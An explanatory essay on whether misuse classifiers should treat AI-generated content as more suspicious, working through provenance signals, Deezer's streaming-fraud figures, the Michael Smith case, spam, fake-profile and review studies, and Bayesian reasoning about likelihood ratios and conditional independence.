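# Should misuse classifiers treat AI-generated content as more suspicious?

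## What is a misuse classifier, and how would it know that content is AI-generated?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores content or accounts for the likelihood of fraud, spam or other abuse. Online platforms rely on these classifiers because people cannot check everything the public uploads. Fernandez (2025) reports in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that people shared 3.2 billion images and 720,000 hours of video online each day in 2020, and that moderation moved from manual checks to machine learning because of such volumes. Banks, marketplaces and insurers run similar classifiers on payments, listings and claims.

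Now that generative AI is cheap, designers of misuse classifiers have to decide whether content should score higher because AI made it. Fraud is one reason a platform might want this. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer, a French music streaming service, were fraudulent in 2025. But honest musicians, illustrators and shopkeepers use the same tools, and one percentage doesn't settle whether that should count against them.

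Music streaming fraud is a simple example. Services typically pay rights holders from a shared pool, roughly in proportion to how often listeners play each track. A fraudster uploads tracks, has automated accounts play them, and collects money that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. The tracks do not have to be good, but it helps to have many of them.

### From signals to a score

A classifier starts from signals, which are measurable facts about an upload or an account. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, the spam filter Spotify announced in 2025 targets accounts that upload in bulk, post many duplicates with altered metadata, manipulate search results, or deliver tracks just over 30 seconds long to collect streams that earn royalties. All of these are behaviours that a person could carry out without AI tools.

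Developers usually turn signals into a score by fitting a model to past cases that reviewers have labeled fraudulent or legitimate. The model learns a weight for each signal, then combines the weights into a single number for each new case. In an invented example, a service scores accounts from 0 to 100, and an account gets 40 points for delivering 500 tracks in a week and another 20 because nearly all of them last 31 seconds, for a total of 60. Real systems combine signals in more complicated ways, and the weight of one signal often depends on the others.

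A score has no effect until the platform chooses a threshold. If the threshold is 70, the system flags every account at or above 70 and leaves this one alone. Lowering it to 55 catches more fraud, but also flags more legitimate accounts, such as that of the sound effects producer who has an innocent reason to deliver hundreds of very short recordings. These mistaken flags are called false positives. In practice, the signals do not separate the two groups perfectly, so moving the threshold to reduce missed fraud increases false positives, and vice versa.

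How bad a false positive is depends on enforcement, meaning what the platform does after a flag. The mildest response is extra review. A platform can also reduce the content's reach, withhold pay, remove the content or ban the account, and it can set a higher threshold for the harsher steps. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify dropped more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations over a year, and that it has removed more than 75 million spam tracks from the service altogether. Spotify calls the first group "AI slop and spam", which combines objections to how people made the music and to how they behaved. People outside Spotify can't tell from the total how many tracks fell under each objection.

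Deezer separates the two more clearly. Its recommendations exclude every track it detects as AI-generated, but it withholds royalties when it finds manipulated streams, whether or not AI made the music. Wendel adds that any future move to remove AI tracks or stop paying for them would need "careful consideration". Mediaweek's *Spotify rolls out tougher AI safeguards* describes Spotify's gradual introduction of the spam filter, with testing meant to protect legitimate creators.

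### How much AI makes something AI-generated?

Content has AI provenance if a generative AI system made it wholly or partly. The word "partly" complicates this definition because AI's share of the work can vary widely. One uploader types a sentence into a music generator and uploads the result. Another writes and sings a song, then uses AI to clean up the recording and add strings. The first track is fully AI-generated, the second is AI-assisted, and other tracks fall in between. Spotify, in a statement that MyJoyOnline reprinted, calls the use of AI tools "a spectrum, not a binary". It supports a standard for song credits that lets artists say whether AI contributed the vocals, the instrumentation or the post-production.

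Services draw the line at different points on this spectrum. Deezer labels only fully AI-generated music. Apple Music has announced labels for music in which AI played a "material role", as Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* explains. Spotify's "AI Persona" badge, announced in August 2026, instead marks profiles whose public face does not represent a real person. Spotify stresses that the badge is not "about how the music was made", so a human singer would not get one for generating every backing track. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Spotify chose this approach because it finds personas easier to label than tracks, which someone has to classify as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted".

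A classifier that receives only a yes or no for AI provenance loses all of this detail, and the loss will probably get worse. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of images, audio and video, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, partly because phones and editing software routinely apply AI improvements. They regard distinguishing cosmetic from editorial changes as a hard problem for the near future.

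### Four provenance signals

A platform cannot directly observe whether content is AI-generated, so it has to rely on provenance signals. The four main kinds are the uploader's disclosure, signed metadata, watermarks and AI detectors.

The easiest way for a classifier to know that content is AI-generated is for the creator to disclose it. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares platform rules and reports that YouTube requires creators to declare AI-generated or altered content if it shows the likeness of a real person, alters footage of real events or depicts a realistic scene. If creators persistently fail to do so, YouTube may remove the content or suspend them from the programme that pays them. TikTok has a similar rule, and its AI label can't be removed once applied. Meta requires creators to label AI-generated video and audio, and it labels images itself when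 it finds embedded signals that they are AI-generated.

An honest disclosure is in some ways the best evidence available, because the uploader knows first-hand what the AI did and did not do. But when an uploader discloses nothing, a platform cannot tell whether they used no AI or used it without saying so, and a person running a fraud has little reason to disclose it. Uploaders also do not always have to disclose AI use. For example, YouTube's requirement may not apply to an AI cartoon that nobody could mistake for reality.

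Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that a platform can check instead of relying on the uploader's word. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Under this standard, the software that creates or edits a file writes a manifest, a block of statements about where the file came from and what happened to it. The software also computes a hash (a short string derived from the file's exact bytes), puts it in the manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the platform knows who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered the file since.

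The check does not show that the statements in the manifest are true. Young and colleagues note that the content can be trusted only as far as the signer. The manifest's link to the file also breaks easily. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing an image or converting it to another format invalidates the hash, even when the picture looks identical. The standard allows looser links that tolerate such changes, but these are easier to forge. Metadata can also be lost in ordinary handling, or someone can remove it. A song that has passed through a distributor and a few audio formats may reach the streaming service with no metadata, whether a person or an AI composed it.

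A watermark is a change to the image or sound itself that is too slight for people to notice but that a matching decoder can detect, often even after compression or editing has destroyed the metadata. If a developer's generator adds a particular watermark to everything it produces and nothing else does, finding that watermark is strong evidence of AI generation. Not finding one is only weak evidence that the content isn't AI-generated, because some developers do not add watermarks, people who run open-source models can leave them out, and a platform may not have access to the right decoder. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks, and forging them is possible too. Young and colleagues focus particularly on what they call reversal attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic.

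The fourth method is to use an AI detector, a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. The main advantage of detectors is that they need no cooperation from the uploader or the company behind the generator. Deezer's detector can recognise the output of widely used music generators such as Suno and Udio, and Wendel says the company has made progress on recognising music from generators for which it has no specific training data. But unlike the other three methods, which produce some kind of record, a detector produces only an estimate. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of in-house image and video detectors at roughly 95% for known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and say off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse. They describe the contest between generators and detectors as permanent. They also point out that people trust a detector's mistakes more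 when the detector is good.

When a platform feeds a detector's estimate into a misuse classifier, both systems can make mistakes, and the detector's can lead to more in the classifier. For example, a detector might wrongly flag a guitarist's recording as AI-generated. That alone doesn't harm the guitarist, but if the flag raises a fraud score, the classifier may then wrongly flag the guitarist for fraud. A reviewer who sees only the fraud flag may not know that the detector had flagged the recording as AI-generated.

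For all four signals, a positive result is usually more informative than a negative one. The first three also depend on the uploader disclosing AI use, or on the developer adding marks and the user leaving them in place. If a platform acts on those three, the AI content it identifies will probably come disproportionately from people who weren't trying to hide that they used AI.

These signals will soon become more common. The transparency duties of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* (2026). They require developers of generative systems to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check uploads for provenance data that meets recognised standards and to show users what they find.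 Lawmakers wrote these rules to inform viewers, but platforms can easily pass the same data to their fraud teams.

### What a platform can do with the answer

The simplest use of provenance is to enforce a rule against AI content. A photography competition may refuse generated images, and a music service could refuse generated songs. Under such a rule, the AI origin is itself the violation, so nobody has to infer fraud. The remaining questions are whether the provenance signal is correct and how much AI assistance the rule permits.

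Some current policies restrict AI-generated content without banning it. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Spotify excludes AI Personas and their music from all its recommendation features, but notifies the people behind the profiles and lets them appeal the label. Deezer also excludes AI tracks from recommendations based on their origin alone, without any finding against the uploader, but one of its stated reasons is to reduce streaming fraud. A rule that seems to be about taste or transparency can therefore rest partly on a correlation between AI origin and misuse.

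A platform can also make provenance one of many inputs to a fraud score. The invented account from earlier has 60 points, and the threshold is 70. If AI provenance adds 15, the account scores 75 and the system flags it, while an account that behaved identically with human-made recordings stays at 60 and isn't flagged. The AI origin then decides the outcome. Whether that is right depends on whether AI provenance should add 15 points, or any at all. Platforms rarely publish such weights. Spotify says only that it uses "available signals" to keep spam and low-effort content out of its recommendations, without specifying whether AI provenance is one of them.

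The platform can instead treat provenance only as a reason for extra review. It moves AI-generated tracks up the review queue, an analyst checks where their streams come from, and any penalty depends on what the analyst finds. An honest uploader may lose some time but keeps the royalties. This is gentler than adding points towards an automatic penalty, but people who use AI still undergo more checks than people who do not.

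### When AI generation is the deception

In some cases none of this delicacy is necessary. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, recounts a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024: an employee joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, and then transferred large sums on their instructions. The colleagues on the screen were fabrications. A forged identity document works in the same way, as does a generated photograph of a broken vase that a buyer sends in to claim a refund. In each case someone presents the content as a record of a real person or event, and AI generation makes that claim false. Good evidence that AI produced the photograph is then close to being evidence of the fraud itself. (AI assistance still needs care even here, since a phone that sharpens a picture of a broken vase has not mended the vase.)

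A song is not ordinarily presented as a record of anything. Streaming fraud consists of automated plays, which would be just as fraudulent if a human orchestra had made the recording. AI is relevant because it makes music easy to produce in bulk. Music Week's *Spotify cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists* quotes Spotify's explanation that tactics such as mass uploads and duplicates have become easier to exploit now that anyone can generate large volumes of music. So AI origin may well correlate with fraud without being part of what makes it fraud. A cloned voice of a famous singer is an intermediate case, because the wrong is impersonation, which a gifted human mimic could also commit. The debate over whether AI origin should count as evidence is about cases like the ordinary song.

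The base rate is the share of a group that has some property, such as the share of uploads to a service that are fraudulent. The prior is the probability of fraud that the service assigns to an upload before examining evidence specific to it. The base rate is the natural starting point for the prior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more common it is among fraudulent uploads than among legitimate ones.

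Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 fraudulent uploads are AI-generated, compared with 20 of every 100 legitimate ones. AI provenance is then three times as common among fraudulent uploads, so its likelihood ratio is 3 and the service has some reason to raise its estimate of fraud above the prior. If honest musicians adopted the same tools until 60 of every 100 legitimate uploads were also AI-generated, the ratio would fall to 1. AI provenance would then carry no information about fraud, even though the service would still be finding as many fraudulent AI tracks as before.

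## How much more often is AI-generated content tied to fraud?

The last example gave the share of an invented service's fraudulent uploads that were AI-generated and the share of its legitimate uploads that were. Real measurements rarely include both, and the figure for legitimate content is usually the missing one. Deezer publishes the share of AI music streams that are fraudulent, while email researchers estimate the share of spam that AI wrote. These two kinds of figures are easy to confuse. AI could write most spam even if only a small fraction of AI-written email were spam, because honest people also write a great deal of email with AI.

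### Music streaming

Deezer has run its AI detector since the beginning of 2025. In January 2026, about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived each day, or 39% of deliveries (Deezer, 2026). By October, Wendel put the number at nearly 90,000, which on peak days was more than half of deliveries. The rise looks even faster in the company's running totals. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026, which leaves almost 120,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026. Deezer does not explain why this is higher than its daily figures, but perhaps the detector also found AI tracks among music that had arrived earlier.

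Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent that year. The gap is very wide, but the January announcement says the 85% figure varied "depending on the month", so the comparison is between the worst month for AI tracks and an annual figure for all music. Deezer gives neither the lowest monthly figure nor the average for AI tracks. Because AI tracks get so few streams, most of the fraudulent streams must have been of music that Deezer did not class as fully AI-generated.

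Deezer's figures also count streams, whereas a misuse classifier usually has to judge tracks or accounts. The figures therefore can't establish the claim by Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, that most AI music on the platform is uploaded to commit fraud, though it may be true. For example, if one fraudster's bots played 1,000 AI tracks a total of one million times, and 9,000 hobbyists each uploaded one AI track that got ten plays, about 92% of the streams would be fraudulent but 90% of the tracks would be legitimate. Stream counts could also understate the share of fraudulent tracks, if fraudsters upload many tracks that their bots rarely play.

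Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations also affects the percentage, because it reduces their genuine listeners. Nobody outside the company can check which streams it labeled fraudulent, or why. Deezer also has a commercial interest in AI-music fraud looking serious, since it has been selling its detector to the rest of the music industry since January 2026, partly to reduce the incentive for that fraud. A second source would therefore be useful, but there is no obvious one. Spotify's totals for deleted tracks do not separate AI music from other spam.

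### Why a streaming fraudster wants AI songs

A criminal case in New York helps explain why AI music might attract so much fraud. In the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice accused a musician of using fake streams to take more than $10 million in royalties. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and Music Business Worldwide reports that he fraudulently collected more than $8 million. The details below are the prosecutors' account, taken from the indictment.

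Smith's scheme exploited the shared royalty pool. He opened accounts on the streaming services under false names, often on family plans because these cost less per user, and ran them in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of his earnings. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, he would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

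Smith had trouble finding enough songs. If he had spread those plays over 100 songs, each would have had more than 6,600 plays a day, and a distributor or streaming service might well have become suspicious. Over 100,000 songs, each would have had fewer than seven a day. In 2018 he wrote to his partners that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around anti-fraud policies. He had already used a music publicist's catalogue and tried selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him nearly enough songs.

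That year he began working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week. Under their 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calorie Screams". By June 2019 he was reporting 88 million streams in total and income of about $110,000 a month.

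AI music therefore helped Smith hide his fraud by letting him keep each song's play count low, since a classifier looking for suspicious songs would pass over those with few plays. Other fraudsters have the same incentive, so we have good reason to expect AI music and fraud to be somewhat correlated on any service that pays by the stream. But Smith was using bots before he had any AI songs. In March 2018, about seven months before he started streaming the AI catalogue, a distributor warned him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US streaming royalties, also says that it identified the fraud early. Smith's case shows how the scheme works, but we can't tell from it how many people who upload AI music are committing this kind of fraud.

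### Email

Email researchers have worked in the opposite direction from Deezer, starting with messages already classed as malicious or unsolicited and asking how many of them AI wrote. The main study is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. It examined emails that Barracuda collected between February 2022 and April 2025.

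Spammers don't disclose their use of AI, so the team had no labels to check a detector against. Instead, they used emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. They counted any of these that the detector flagged as AI-generated as a false positive, which let them estimate how often it was wrong about human writing. They could then run it on later emails and see how far the share of flags rose above that rate.

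Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise attacks. In these attacks, the criminal typically writes to a senior person, such as a finance director, and asks for a wire transfer. Such messages need precision more than volume, which may be why attackers have been slower to automate them. The researchers regard both percentages as conservative. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so the real shares are higher if AI helps messages get past filters.

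The AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently so that attackers could test which wording worked best. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao says attackers are mostly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies. Honest salespeople also want AI to improve their emails, especially if they are writing in a second language.

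Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) proposes that AI authorship could be a valuable indicator for a spam filter, and says the company was building a detector to use this way. In the same post, Barracuda praises AI for helping people who are not native speakers or do not know the local business etiquette. The post contains no data comparing this kind of use with spam.

The closest thing to a comparison is *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated), from the security company Mimecast. It sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025, both benign and malicious. The AI-written share peaked at 10%, which suggests that AI writing was much rarer in email generally than in spam. But Mimecast used its own detector on its own customers' mail and does not give a false positive rate for human-written emails, so dividing Barracuda's 51% by Mimecast's 10% would not give a reliable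 ratio.

The spam estimates are also now 20 months old. A more recent report, Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026), covers 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and classes about one in three as malicious or spam. This is a useful base rate for abuse, but it doesn't update the estimate of how much of it AI wrote.

### Profile pictures

Social media provides one of the few comparisons with data on both sides. Operators of fake accounts started using AI-generated faces early. In late 2019, Facebook took down a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that had spent over $9 million on advertisements supporting Donald Trump. Some of them used AI-generated profile pictures. Generated faces are useful to these operators because a reverse image search can't trace them to a real person, as it could with a stolen photograph.

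Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, searched for AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter. They collected the pictures of nearly 15 million accounts whose tweets appeared in a random 1% sample of public tweets over nine days in March 2023. Their detector flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052%, as AI-generated. From pictures they checked by hand, they estimated that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real and that the detector had missed about 3% of the generated ones.

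Nine months later, the researchers checked the accounts again. Twitter had suspended 52% of those with AI-generated faces, compared with 5% of a random sample of the others. This is much better evidence than a percentage alone, because the same team checked both groups in the same way. It is also less prone to selection bias than most work on fake accounts, because the researchers started from a broad sample of active users rather than a list of suspects.

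Some of the difference came from a single operation. The researchers found a cluster of 1,579 accounts, a fifth of all those with AI faces, that posted strings of unconnected English words followed by the same Chinese hashtag. Nearly all of them were created within five days in February 2023. Even if Twitter had suspended every account in the cluster, the suspension rate among the other accounts with AI faces would still be about 40%.

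Account age is harder to rule out as an explanation. More than half of the accounts with AI faces were created in 2023, so they were less than eleven weeks old when the researchers found them. Only 6% of the other accounts were that new. Twitter may well suspend new accounts more often regardless of their picture, and it knows the age of every account without needing an AI detector. Measuring how much the face itself adds would require comparing accounts of the same age, instead of comparing against a random sample.

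The detector was also trained to find realistic faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which was already known to be popular with makers of fake accounts. It would not normally flag someone who used AI to turn their own photograph into a cartoon. The results therefore apply to realistic portraits of nonexistent people, which are closer to a forged document than to an ordinary AI song. A suspension also shows only that Twitter judged an account to have broken its rules. Outsiders cannot verify that judgement, and Twitter suspends accounts for reasons other than fraud.

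Even with so strong a correlation, AI-generated faces can account for a very small part of the problem. If the random sample is representative, Twitter suspended roughly 750,000 of the 15 million accounts, and only about 4,000 of those, or one in 190, had an AI-generated face. Treating these faces as suspicious would have helped Twitter with only those 4,000 accounts.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, found a similarly low prevalence by another method. Generators of this type place the eyes in almost the same position in every picture, so the team searched for that pattern and had people check the matches. They estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter users had such a face, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. They also describe 1,420 accounts with AI faces that spread scams and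 spam or amplified coordinated messages. Collections like this tend to come from investigations into inauthentic accounts, so they are more useful for learning how fraudsters use AI faces than for estimating what share of accounts with AI faces are fraudulent.

### Online reviews

*Combat AI With AI* (2023), an early study of restaurant reviews on Yelp, cannot show how often AI-written reviews are dishonest, because it treats AI-generated reviews as fake. Under that definition, a diner's honest review would count as fake if ChatGPT had tidied it up. The study does report that the reviews it classed as AI-generated gave higher ratings, were easier to read and came from users with less established reputations.

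In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. Trustpilot had verified some of these reviews by linking them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers reasoned that anyone posting fake reviews would mostly post unverified ones. If AI was helping the fake reviewers, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones when OpenAI released a better model or cut its prices. This comparison didn't require the researchers to decide which reviews AI wrote.

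They found that in the week after such events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little. The authors think businesses may be using AI to attack their competitors. They also note that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would skew the reviews left for them to study.

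The pattern could also have a more innocent explanation. A better model may make it easier for annoyed customers to write complaints, and those customers may be more likely than satisfied ones to post without verification. Comparing verified with unverified reviews rules out many other explanations, but not this one. Lerman and colleagues measured a shift in ratings, and say they cannot estimate how many reviews AI wrote.

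Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has stayed fairly stable from year to year. That could mean AI has not led to many more fake reviews, or that Trustpilot is missing the additional ones. So there is no good figure for how much more common AI-generated text is among fake reviews than among honest ones.

### How much honest writing is AI-generated?

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. Their method estimates how much of a collection AI wrote or substantially modified, but doesn't classify individual documents. Like the email researchers, they measured false positives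 using text from before ChatGPT. The rates were about 1.5% for complaints and 2–3% for press releases, so false positives explain only a small part of the later figures.

The table shows their estimates alongside those for email. Some complaints and press releases are dishonest, but nobody selected these collections because they looked suspicious.

| Kind of text | Source | Date of estimate | Share attributed to AI |
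|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | Barracuda | April 2025 | 51% |
| Press releases on Newswire | Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | 24% |
| Consumer finance complaints | Liang and colleagues | August 2024 | 18% |
| Business email compromise | Barracuda | April 2025 | 14% |
| United Nations press releases | Liang and colleagues | Third quarter of 2024 | 14% |
| Mixed sample of email | Mimecast | Highest month up to March 2025 | 10% |
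| All LinkedIn job postings | Liang and colleagues | October 2023 | 3–4% |

The comparison is rough because the dates and detectors differ, and because Liang and colleagues estimate shares of text while the other two sources count emails. Still, AI's share of spam is about twice the highest figure for any of the ordinary collections, and several times most of the others. In these figures, business email compromise, such as a fraudulent request for a wire transfer, was about as likely to be written by AI as a United Nations press release. A filter that became more suspicious of all AI-written email might therefore catch more spam but gain almost nothing against business email compromise, one of the more damaging kinds of email fraud.

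Honest use also varies between groups. Among small companies, those founded after 2015 had AI-modified text in 10–15% of their postings for certain roles, while those founded before 1980 mostly stayed below 5%. The AI share was 19.9% in complaints from areas with fewer university graduates and 17.4% in complaints from areas with more. A platform whose honest users are mostly young businesses would have more legitimate AI content than these averages suggest, so a correlation between AI content and fraud measured on another platform might not hold there.

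These rates have probably changed since. Adoption seemed to level off by 2024, but Liang and colleagues point out that text from newer models may be harder to detect. If honest writers have since adopted AI faster than spammers, the gap for spam has narrowed, but the available data are not enough to tell whether they have.

For music, there is no estimate of honest use for such a table. Deezer could probably produce one from data it already holds by reporting what percentage of the tracks on which it has found no stream manipulation are flagged as AI-generated by its detector. That group would still include some undetected fraud, but the result would be much closer to the missing percentage than another count of fraudulent streams.

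## How much should AI origin change the odds of fraud?

Deezer's figures are enough to calculate the AI share of legitimate streams, and so to estimate how strongly AI origin indicates fraud. They do not give the AI share of legitimate tracks.

### Bayes' rule with Deezer's figures

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 8% of streams are fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 8 to 92. The rule is then a single multiplication:

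odds of fraud after the evidence = odds of fraud before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the odds before considering the evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4, or 75%.

If 2% of streams on Deezer are of AI tracks, the middle of the company's range of 1–3%, then 10,000 streams include 200 AI streams. If 85% of those are fraudulent, 170 are fraudulent and 30 are legitimate. If 8% of all streams are fraudulent, the 10,000 include 800 fraudulent streams and 9,200 legitimate ones. AI tracks therefore account for 21% of the fraudulent streams (170 of 800) but only 0.33% of the legitimate ones (30 of 9,200). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 65. Multiplying the prior odds of 8 to 92 by 65 gives odds of about 5.7 to 1, which matches the 85% fraud rate assumed for AI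 streams.

A ratio of 65 is very high. It equals the odds of fraud among AI streams (85 to 15) divided by the odds among all streams (8 to 92). Neither depends on how common AI streams are, so the ratio stays the same if AI tracks get 1% or 3% of streams instead of 2%, but the share of fraud that involves AI tracks changes.

| AI share of all streams | Likelihood ratio | AI share of fraudulent streams | Fraud rate among other streams |
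|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 11% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 65 | 21% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 65 | 32% | 5.6% |

The ratio is much more sensitive to the fraud rate among AI streams, and 85% was the rate in the worst month. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (September 2025) put the rate at up to 70% and the AI share of streams at about 0.5%. At 70%, the likelihood ratio falls to 27, and AI tracks account for only about 4% of the fraud. At a hypothetical full-year average of 50%, the ratio would be about 12. So 65 is best read as the upper end of a wide range.

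The ratio could also be very different on a service that, unlike Deezer, recommends AI tracks, because those tracks might get more legitimate streams there. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track per person may not amount to much listening, but AI music is clearly reaching real people. If it made up 1% of legitimate streams on another service, and still 21% of fraudulent ones, the likelihood ratio there would be 21.

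### Most AI streams are fraudulent, but most fraudulent streams are not AI

Most fraudulent streams are of music not made by AI, even though 85% of AI-music streams are fraudulent, because AI music makes up a small share of all streams. If that share is 2%, there are 49 other streams for every AI-music stream, and 79% of fraudulent streams are of other music. At a 3% share, that figure falls to 68%.

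Lawyers call a version of this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, a name that comes from Thompson and Schumann's (1987) study of how people interpret statistical evidence in criminal trials. Suppose 1% of innocent people share the culprit's blood type. In a city of a million people, about 10,000 innocent residents would have that blood type. A juror who commits the fallacy would still conclude that a defendant with that blood type has only a 1% chance of being innocent.

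The confusion matters for a misuse classifier because it makes human-made music look safer than it is. If a stream is not of an AI track, the probability that it is fraudulent falls only from 8% to 6.4%. A fraud team that thought most fraudulent streams were of AI tracks might stop looking closely at streams of human-made music, where most of the fraud is.

### Streams are not people

So far the calculation has been about streams, which is appropriate if a service is deciding whether to pay for a particular stream. But services also suspend accounts, and a few accounts can produce most of the streams.

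In an invented example, 1,000 people upload AI music. Fifty are fraudsters whose bots give them 10,770 streams each, and the other 950 are honest and get 100 streams each. The fraudsters get 538,500 streams in total and the honest uploaders get 95,000, so 85% of the streams are fraudulent, but only 5% of the uploaders are fraudsters. A service that suspended all 1,000 because of the 85% figure would suspend 19 honest people for every fraudster.

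Even if 5% of AI uploaders are fraudsters, they may be no more suspicious than anyone else. Suppose the invented service also has 3,700 people who upload only human-made music, and 5% of them, or 185, are fraudsters too. Each gets 10,770 bot streams, the same as each AI fraudster. The other 3,515 are honest musicians with about 8,260 streams each, since human-made music has a much larger audience. As in the calculation above, AI tracks get 2% of streams, 85% of AI streams are fraudulent, and 8% of all streams are fraudulent. The likelihood ratio for a stream is still 65, but for an uploader it is exactly 1, because AI uploaders and everyone else are equally likely to be fraudsters. AI streams have a higher fraud rate only because honest AI uploaders have so few listeners.

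The real ratio for uploaders is probably higher than 1, given how useful AI music was to Michael Smith. It could even be higher than the ratio for streams, if fraudsters divide their plays among many accounts. But the published figures fit all of these possibilities.

News coverage sometimes confuses streams with uploads. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) adds in the headline that "most of it is fraud", although Deezer's fraud percentages are for streams. If AI tracks were half of all uploads and most were fraudulent, more than a quarter of all uploads would be fraudulent. That is possible, but Deezer has published no such figure.

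### When listening patterns make provenance redundant

The likelihood ratio of 65 applies when the service knows only whether AI made the track being streamed. Usually it knows much more. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025), a study of how to divide subscription revenue so that fraud is unprofitable, notes that services such as Spotify have models for assessing whether a stream is legitimate, based on its IP location, listening patterns and other information. None of this information depends on who or what made the music.

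Here is an invented example of what such evidence can do to the value of provenance. Suppose a service can sort every stream into one of two groups, bot-like or ordinary. Of the bot-like streams, 95% are fraudulent, and of the ordinary ones, 1%. These rates are the same for AI tracks and human-made tracks. Suppose also that 89% of AI streams are bot-like, compared with 6% of other streams. The fraud rates are then:

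- AI streams: 89% × 95% + 11% × 1% = about 85%
- other streams: 6% × 95% + 94% × 1% = about 6.6%

These rates are almost the same as those in the Deezer calculation, so AI origin on its own would again look like very strong evidence of fraud. But once the service knows whether a stream is bot-like, the track's origin doesn't change the odds. A bot-like stream has a 95% chance of being fraudulent and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, whether or not AI made the track. AI origin and fraud are correlated overall but independent among streams with the same listening pattern, which statisticians call conditional independence.

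A designer who ignores this will count the same evidence twice. In the example, the correct probability of fraud for an AI track with ordinary listeners is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the classifier then multiplies those odds by 65 because the track is AI-generated, they become 65 to 99, or about 40%. The mistake makes little difference to bot-like streams, which were already almost certain to be fraudulent, but it makes honest musicians with real listeners look much more suspicious than they are.

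*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) recounts an incident with the same structure. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race was correlated with being an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so for anyone who looked at his clothes, his race gave no further evidence about whether he was an attendant.

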